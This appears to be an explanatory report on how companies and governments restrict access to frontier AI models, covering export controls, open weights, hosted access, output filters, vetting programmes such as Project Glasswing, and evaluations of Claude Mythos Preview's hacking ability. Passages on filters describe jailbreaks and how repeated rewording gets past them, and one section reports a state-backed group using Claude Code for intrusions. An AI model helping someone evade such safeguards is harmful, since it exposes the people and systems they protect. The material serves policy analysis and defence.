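# Controlling access to capable general-purpose AI models: security, industrial policy and the precedent of cryptography

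## What does it mean to control access to an AI model?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of task, from writing software to analysing laboratory results. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at the time, and few organisations can make one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index in which the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and account for all fifty of the top-ranked models. Most other countries use what American and Chinese companies supply.

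Controlling access to an AI model means deciding who may use it, for what, and on whose computers. Companies and governments do this because hackers and intelligence services use the same models that factories, laboratories and ministries use for ordinary work. A developer can offer its strongest model only to approved customers. A government can block the sale of the chips that models run on. It can also require a licence before any foreigner uses a particular model, as the United States did for the first time in June 2026.

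The main legal tool is export control, which requires government permission before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign countries or persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. A model that finds flaws in software is clearly dual-use, since the software's owner can repair the flaws it finds and a thief can use them to break in.

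### How developers make and run a model

A model is a very large network of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the errors in its output and adjusts the weights to reduce them. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode most of what the model has learned.

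According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, and train it to refuse harmful requests. A leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

Running the finished model is a much smaller job than creating it. A computer loads the weights, passes the user's text through them and produces a reply. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file would be 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But for the model to answer at a useful speed, the weights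 have to be in the fast memory of a group of AI chips. A model of this kind is therefore cheap to copy, expensive to run and far more expensive to create, and much of the difficulty of controlling access comes from those differences in cost.

Users reach a model in two main ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers. The user sends a request through an app, or through a programming interface (API) that connects other software to the model, and receives only the reply. The provider can read the request, refuse it or close the account. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot see what they do with them. American companies generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

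Some providers offer an intermediate level of access by letting customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. People often call open-weight models "open source", but this is usually wrong because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code. Someone who downloads such a model can run and alter it but cannot check how its developers produced it.

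### Five places to restrict access

An engineer at a Malaysian company that makes electronic components might want a model to spot defects on the production line and to search for security flaws in the software that runs the machines. Other people could stop her at five points.

She might first try to get computing power so that her company can run a model itself. BIS has tightened controls on advanced chips bound for China since October 2022. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS extended licence requirements for such chips to Malaysia and four other countries on 19 November 2026, citing the risk that buyers there would pass them on. An exception covers qualifying buyers with American headquarters, but her company has none, so its supplier needs a licence.

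She could rent time in a data centre instead. If her company had a Chinese parent, the same rule would still apply, because it requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide significant computing power to firms headquartered in China. This gives cloud providers a role in enforcement. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to screen its customers and the applicant to list remote users from eight places, including Russia and Iran.

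A government can license or stop the next shipment of chips at will, and a data centre can end a rental, but BIS cannot easily recover a chip already installed in a factory in Penang. It uses future orders as leverage instead. Data centres that were serving Chinese firms before the November rule have 90 days to obtain a licence, and those that carry on without one are threatened with "future export restrictions". Chips are still easier to track than files. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues for regulating hardware for this reason, saying that weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". Encryption is software, and the United States failed to stop its spread in the 1990s. The BIS complaint about resale suggests that tracing chips is also hard.

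The second point is the weights, where the developer has most of the power. The engineer cannot get them if the developer keeps them private, but needs nobody's permission once they are published. She has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, since early November 2026. Huawei has announced that its own AI systems can run it, so American chips are not the only option. Manufacturers already build on open-weight models. The Chinese state-media article *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (People's Daily, 2026) describes how the Chinese display maker BOE built a model for its factories from Chinese open-weight models and its own production data. On one of BOE's lines, an AI system detects a microscopic defect, works out a repair and directs the equipment to carry it out.

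A company may have reason to give away an expensive model if it lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone who wants it. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers for this reason three days after it unveiled an earlier version, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights lets other firms run the model for users on their own hardware, and that American chip controls make this strategy more attractive to Chinese developers, though they don't fully explain it. Moonshot can still sell its own hosted version.

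A state can also control weights by requiring a licence to send them abroad. The United States introduced such a requirement in January 2025 for the most advanced closed models, announced four months later that it would not enforce it, and formally removed it in November 2026. A developer that withholds weights can still publish them later, but once they are published, neither it nor any government can recall them. Hugging Face can take a file down, which deters casual users, but copies elsewhere still work. Theft would have the same effect as publication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but cited research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

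Most engineers in her position would instead open an account with a provider. The hosted service is therefore the third point of control, and the quickest to use. The developer can exclude a country, a type of customer or a single person. A cloud company that resells the model can do the same to its own clients, and a state can give orders to either. These restrictions can be reversed. Under the American order of June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models worldwide within hours and restored the more widely used one on 1 July. But if the engineer's production line depends on the model, it cannot recover the weeks it lost. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that it is also unsettled whether a company that answers a foreigner's question has legally "exported" anything.

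Even if she keeps her account, the provider can still restrict particular outputs, which is the fourth point of control. Her questions about defects go through, but her request to find flaws in the machine software may be blocked, because an attacker who had stolen that software would make much the same request. Developers block such requests by training the model to refuse them and by adding filters that scan inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards, typically a prompt worded so that the model gives help it should have refused. The provider can tighten a filter, or loosen it for a customer whose identity it has checked, but it cannot take back an answer it has already given.

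Governments may also have authority over a model's outputs. American export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this arguably includes some of a model's outputs, such as help with software for cyberattacks. None of these controls works on a downloaded model, because the user can undo its refusals with further training and no provider is monitoring its use.

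A second reason for providers to guard outputs is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the engineer saved enough good answers about defects, her company could train a small model on them and keep using it after losing the account. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it does not directly advance the frontier, but it lets others reproduce some of a model's abilities even when the provider keeps the weights private.

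Finally, her company could hire somebody who knows how to build or adapt models. Employers control this knowledge by choosing whom to recruit and which staff may see the weights. Cloud providers have little say over it, but states have more. Since 15 September 2026, China has been able to bar people from leaving the country if it deems them a danger to industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Even before that, Beijing had reportedly stopped senior AI engineers from travelling because it feared Western companies would poach them, according to the Globe and Mail's *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026).

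The United States also restricts what foreigners can learn inside the country. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, so sharing it with a Malaysian researcher in a California laboratory may require a licence. A government can lift a travel ban or grant a licence at any time, but it cannot remove what an expert has already learned. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the movement of experts to make controls on frontier AI largely ineffective over time.

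### Security and industrial policy

Governments restrict access for two reasons, and officials often give both at once. The security aim is to prevent harm, such as a cyberattack or help with a weapon. The industrial-policy aim is to keep or win an economic advantage for the country's own firms. The case of the Malaysian engineer helps show which aim is behind a restriction. A government concerned only with security has no reason to refuse her once it is satisfied that she will neither misuse the model nor pass it to someone who would, but a government that wants to protect a domestic manufacturer from her company would still have a reason to refuse.

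Real measures mix security and industrial aims. In announcing its November rule, BIS (2026) committed itself both to the worldwide adoption of American technology and to keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. The January rule on chips for China also mixes these aims in its conditions, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff lists in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. For security, the exporter must confirm that the chips will not go to military or weapons-related users. To protect supply for American buyers, it must also show that the chips' total computing power will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. This cap also serves security by limiting how much computing power China gets.

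The aims can also conflict. Suppose the American government, worried about espionage, required a licence before any foreigner could handle the weights of a frontier model. This would not affect ordinary customers of a hosted service, who never receive the weights, but under the deemed-export rule it would apply to the developer's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein argues that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the security problems that prompted it, and over a longer period would make it very hard for American companies to recruit the foreign talent on which their lead depends. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has already fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. The June 2026 order did cover Anthropic's foreign employees, but two weeks later the Commerce Department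 exempted them for the more restricted of the two models.

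## What harms are access restrictions meant to prevent?

A security official deciding whether the Malaysian engineer may use a frontier model would have three worries. The engineer, or someone with her password, might use it to break into computers. She might get help with a biological or chemical weapon. Or a rival state's armed forces or spies might end up using the model. The evidence on these risks is very uneven. Testers have measured hacking ability in detail, because they can let a model attack a simulated network without hurting anybody. Tests on biological weapons have to rely on safer substitutes, and states rarely publish what AI does for their weapons laboratories.

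### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic said the model had needed no human steering to find nearly all of the flaws the company described. It offered the model first to selected companies and maintainers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

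Some law firms writing about Mythos Preview confuse it with Claude Mythos 5, a later model that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 is only modestly better at cyber tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Mythos Preview also had two versions, a weaker early one and the one Anthropic gave its partners. Testers published results for both, which explains some of the disagreement about how good the model was.

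Anthropic sells Claude Mythos Preview, so outside measurements of its abilities matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, first gave it puzzles in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

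AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. Both networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI said it could not tell from these tests whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

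AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a later, harder test that simulates a research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while their predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the newer of the two typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. At that price, an attacker could afford to try many targets.

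AISI's results come with many caveats. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, no human security team was watching, one standard Windows protection was off, and a faulty router setting gave the models an easier start than intended. The security firm Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model would reach the company's "Critical" threshold, which covers models able to attack many hardened, critical systems without human help.

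Simulations can also be harder than reality, because many organisations are less secure than AISI's simulated research company. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

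### How much of the risk is new?

None of these results alone shows that withholding a model prevents harm. That depends on marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If a free program can break into a network as well as the model does, keeping the model from hackers would not prevent the break-in. Measuring marginal risk therefore requires a comparison group.

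AISI's first test of Mythos Preview compared it with Opus 4.6, which a would-be attacker could already pay to use in April 2026. Judging by that test, a general release of Mythos Preview would have added six more completed steps on average and a three-in-ten chance of finishing the attack with no human help. That is a large gain for somebody who cannot hack. The gain is probably smaller for an experienced crew, who could take over where Opus 4.6 got stuck, but AISI did not test people and models working together.

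On 30 April AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same simulation in 2 of 10 attempts (its later figures say 3). Anthropic had estimated that a rival would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Once the public could use GPT-5.5, releasing Mythos Preview to the public would have added less risk than it would have three weeks earlier.

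It would still have added some. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure the ability to build exploits, which are working methods for using a known flaw to make a program do something it should not. Epoch AI treats this as a separate skill from finding the flaw, which an attacker has to do first.

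The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, which meant much more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a much-audited program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it.

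Anthropic's stated reason for the limited release relies on the better-supported half of this. Writing for the company in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

### Why safeguards cannot simply block attackers

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at writing and reasoning about code. A developer cannot easily remove the hacking ability without damaging that general skill. The developer can train the model to refuse all requests to find flaws in software, but that would also block engineers who want to fix them.

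Allowing a model to point out flaws but not to show how to exploit them would also hinder defenders, who need exploits too. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised so few false alarms. The internet company Cloudflare and the security firm Palo Alto Networks both noted that the model could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, so they knew which minor flaws to fix first. Defenders whose model refuses to do this have to check a long list of suspected flaws by hand.

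Repairs can also help attackers. When a software maker publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and every customer who has not yet updated is exposed. So a provider can learn little from the wording of a request about the harm that may follow. It helps more to know who is asking and whether they are responsible for the software. The same problem came up in the June 2026 dispute over the safeguards on another Anthropic model, Fable 5.

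### What defenders did with early access

A restricted release is supposed to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Anthropic said in its 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. At one bank, the restricted model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

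Large American banks had particular reason to hurry. In April the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called their leaders to Washington to brief them on the threat. A letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) names JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Bank of America as having access. The banks found hundreds to thousands of flaws, according to East & Partners' *US banks accelerate cybersecurity upgrades following AI vulnerability findings* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Most were of low or moderate risk, but the model could link them into something more serious. The banks passed warnings to smaller institutions that had no access. Regulators suspended inspections of banks' cybersecurity so that staff could work on repairs, according to The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams*.

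Less is public about government systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, has piloted the use of Mythos to scan federal software. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISA uses Anthropic AI to scan federal code for flaws*, cites unnamed sources who say the pilot found several flaws but did not disclose how many or how serious they were. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American military and intelligence networks, has reportedly searched its own systems and Microsoft's products for flaws.

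Software flaws have been fixed much more slowly than they have been found. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, and 75 had been patched. The company pointed out that the customary 90-day period for repairs had barely begun and that it was probably undercounting the fixes. It also conceded that it was adding to the load on already overwhelmed maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

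Three months later, little had changed. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 26,153 that the company said it had found. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. People had not yet reviewed most of the 26,153, so an unknown share will turn out to be false alarms or trivial. Claude also overrated the severity of flaws, classing 91.5 per cent as serious where the software's maintainers agreed on only 51.3 per cent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but these figures come from Anthropic's records. They cover open-source software, where repairs depend on outsiders; companies fixing their own code have moved faster.

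### Attackers against defenders

Some security experts doubt that Mythos Preview ever justified special treatment. The cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier calls Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he rejects the claim that the model finds flaws better than its rivals and complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its figures. The curl result and Epoch AI's analysis partly support his view on finding flaws, but the benchmarks on exploits count against it.

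Recent attacks also give sceptics some support. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to hosted ones. They exploited familiar weaknesses, and the agency said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools did change the speed, persistence and cost of attacks. Withholding the best American model does not stop an attacker who is content with a cheap open one, and the NCSC says that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen.

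Sceptics can argue that wide access would favour defence, because a program contains a limited number of flaws and its owner can search the code before selling it. If every small bank and volunteer maintainer had the best tools, attackers would have fewer flaws to exploit. A restricted release protects the large companies given access, while everyone else has to wait for their warnings. There are signs that AI-assisted repair can work on a large scale. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in October alone.

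Supporters of restrictions argue that finding flaws no longer holds defenders back. Maintainers who have asked for fewer reports would gain little from a wider release, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argues that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defensive systems are not yet reliable enough to trust. An attacker loses very little if an AI agent crashes the target system, but a hospital cannot take that risk with its own network.

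Both sides have a point, and which one weighs more depends on how long the restriction lasts. In the first weeks, a head start for the makers of browsers and operating systems protects even people who have never heard of the model, because they receive the repaired software automatically. After rivals have caught up, the restriction mostly keeps out small defenders, since attackers can go elsewhere. The speed of progress shortens the useful period. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. (AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more to measure with, so the exact rate is uncertain.)

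### Biological and chemical weapons

A successful biological attack could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, and people cannot be protected from a pathogen as quickly as software can be patched, so even a small increase in the probability of an attack is worth worrying about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is only weak evidence that the models provide it, and better tests since then have given mixed results.

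Models know a lot about virology. For *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues wrote 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists, answering questions in their own specialisms with internet access, averaged about 22 per cent. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored about 44 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts.

But laboratory work takes more than good answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of standard virology-related tasks. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on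 four of the five individual tasks. The pooled results suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but they were also compatible with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

This is a direct measurement of marginal risk, and it suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave little extra help to beginners working alone. It does not show whether the same is true of the far stronger models of late 2026, or of trained biologists, who already have the manual skills that the novices lacked. Evidence on chemical weapons is thinner still. People who make medicines and pesticides routinely ask about toxicity, so these questions raise the same difficulty as programmers' questions about software flaws.

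### Use by rival states

Unlike a lone criminal, a hostile government has money, experts and often its own models. The best-documented case is espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but some of the AI's findings were false, so the hackers had to check its results. There was no comparison group, and a state hacking team might well have managed the same break-ins by hand with more staff. According to Martin, the FBI has separately warned that state-sponsored groups and criminals are using an AI hacking tool called Artex.

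The public evidence on military planning is largely researchers' claims about their own systems. Reuters (2025), in *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take human planners 48 hours. No one outside the team has shown that the resulting plans were good. The system ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, so no American restriction on hosted access could have stopped it. There is almost no public evidence on weapons research, although a model that speeds up civilian physics or materials science would presumably speed up military research in those fields too.

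The argument for restricting rival states' access is mostly about relative advantage. Anthropic's April announcement said that the new cyber abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. Anthropic would profit from such a lead, but that does not make the argument wrong. A rival gains from access only to the extent that the American model is better than the best one it can already run, and for China that gap is a matter of months. Rival states can make the same argument about American models, and China's intelligence chief has warned about what those models could do. It is unclear whether any part of the American government has used Mythos for attack, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*.

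## How do AI companies decide who may use their strongest models?

AI companies were restricting access to their models years before any government ordered them to. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had published a replica.

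A staged release ends with the weights in public, so it can only delay unrestricted access. For more lasting control, Toby Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that developers should offer only hosted access, which would let them set different limits for different users and change those limits later. Anthropic and OpenAI now sell their strongest models this way.

### Project Glasswing and what replaced it

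When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it picked the users itself. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members agreed to share lessons with each other where they could. Once the free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. (A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.)

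Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more members from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it excludes almost every small organisation. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools this strong.

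In the same post, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. It released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, a week later, so outsiders had little time to check what had changed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released the model because it believed its new guardrails made it safe enough.

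Since 6 October, security workers have been able to apply for access instead of waiting for Anthropic to choose them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access, all of which include Mythos models.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
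| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

Glasswing members are moving to Specialized Access. The US government helps review every new application for that tier, so the company no longer decides on the most sensitive applications alone.

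The Malaysian engineer could do much of her work with Anthropic's public models, which will review code and fix known problems. If they blocked her when she tried to confirm a suspected flaw, her employer could apply for Defense Access. It would have to prove its identity, describe its security work and confirm that staff log in with more than a password. It would also have to replace, at least every seven days, the digital keys that connect its software to Claude. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer allow these long-lived keys in this tier. Anthropic normally stores members' requests and the models' replies to look for misuse. Members need separate approval to use the models on behalf of their own customers.

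Red Team Access requires evidence of professional standing. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates and provide evidence of a recent job.

According to an October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic may turn away applicants whose main business has nothing to do with defence or whose identity it cannot confirm. It also considers whether a government could force the applicant to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A refused applicant can try again after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

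### OpenAI's vetted users

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In May 2026 it illustrated the programme with the example of a user asking for a working exploit against a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 might flag the conversation and direct the user to the programme, or it might refuse to write the exploit but offer a defensive alternative, such as a tool that checks whether a website is running a vulnerable version.

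Verified users get fewer refusals on approved tasks. A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be more permissive. IT Brief New Zealand reports that individuals using the most permissive models must turn on extra account security, while organisations can instead confirm that their login system resists phishing. Applicants may have to describe their organisation and the defensive work they plan to do, and OpenAI warned in June that approval "is not automatic". OpenAI has since developed GPT-6 Cyber, one of the models that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares with Anthropic's own.

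### Identity, nationality and ownership

Identity checks help a company enforce its bans. If an account requires only an email address, a banned user can open a new one within minutes. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a procedure in which the user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's system, for example when reviewing an appeal.

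The ID checks applied to only a small number of flagged Claude accounts, according to a company spokesman cited in SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). They still worried people, partly because of Persona's record. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*, the chat service Discord dropped its own plans with Persona after researchers found that the firm had compared users' biometric data with government watchlists.

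The law firm HSF Kramer wrote that Anthropic had updated its privacy policy to indicate that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, "presumably" to comply with the June 2026 export order. This guess about the motive is probably wrong, unless HSF Kramer had a different notice in mind. Anthropic published the new policy on 8 June, four days before the order, and had announced the Persona checks in April. An Anthropic engineer also said the change had nothing to do with the restricted models. The policy's verification clause, which ConductAtlas reproduces, covers an image of the identity document, details such as its number and the holder's date of birth, and facial data. The clause does not mention nationality, though a passport would reveal it.

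The June order led to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. Checking driving licences would not have solved this, since licences in most American states do not show citizenship.

Anthropic's ban on Chinese companies depends on who owns the customer. Anthropic already refused to serve China and some other places, but companies there were getting round the ban through foreign subsidiaries. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any firm majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those places, wherever the firm operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that authoritarian governments can legally compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) describes a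 wider aim of preventing an American adversary from advancing in AI.

If the engineer's company had a Chinese majority owner, the rule would stop her from using Claude even to spot defects on the production line. A firm with a 49 per cent Chinese stake would pass, even if its Chinese shareholder had great influence over it. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China either, but RTÉ reports that some people there use both companies' products through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location.

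### Filters on requests

After admitting a user, a company still has to decide which requests to answer. A typical filter is a separate program, often a small AI model, that estimates how likely a request or reply is to be harmful. The company chooses how high that estimate must be before the filter acts. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

Anthropic relies heavily on filters to separate its public models from its restricted ones. The public can use Fable 5.2 and only vetted users can use Mythos 5.2, but both are the same underlying model. When Fable's filters flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, they often send it to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The user still gets an answer, so a mistaken flag does less harm than it would if Fable refused the question.

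Fable 5.2's safeguards seem to make little difference to many users. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. The test is little guide to security work, where honest requests look much more like attacks. Anthropic warns that the filters may block work that even vetted users' tier allows.

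An invented example shows why filters make so many mistakes. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. The filter blocks 95 malicious requests, but it also blocks 9,999 legitimate ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,094 blocked requests is malicious.

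This happens because honest requests outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to one. If the provider cut the rate of wrongful blocks to 0.1 per cent, it would block about 1,000 honest requests, and about 9 per cent of all blocked requests would be malicious. The mistakes would mostly affect people who work in security, because their questions look the most suspicious. Vetting lets the provider loosen the filter for them without loosening it for everyone.

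The example also makes the filter look safer than it is, because attackers can reword a request and try again. If each new wording had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts. Real attackers also learn from their failures. A provider therefore has to watch for patterns across an account's requests and close the account before the attacker succeeds. This is one reason Anthropic's programme normally requires data to be stored and people to review suspicious activity.

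### Keeping the weights from thieves

Somebody who stole the weights could run the model without any of these checks. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, identified 38 ways to attack an AI company's weights. They also defined five levels of security by the attackers that each should withstand:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
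3. Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders.
4. Routine operations by the world's leading cyber powers.
5. Those powers' highest-priority operations.

For the third level, RAND imagined about ten skilled people with several months and a million dollars, and for the fifth, about a thousand people with years to work and up to a billion dollars.

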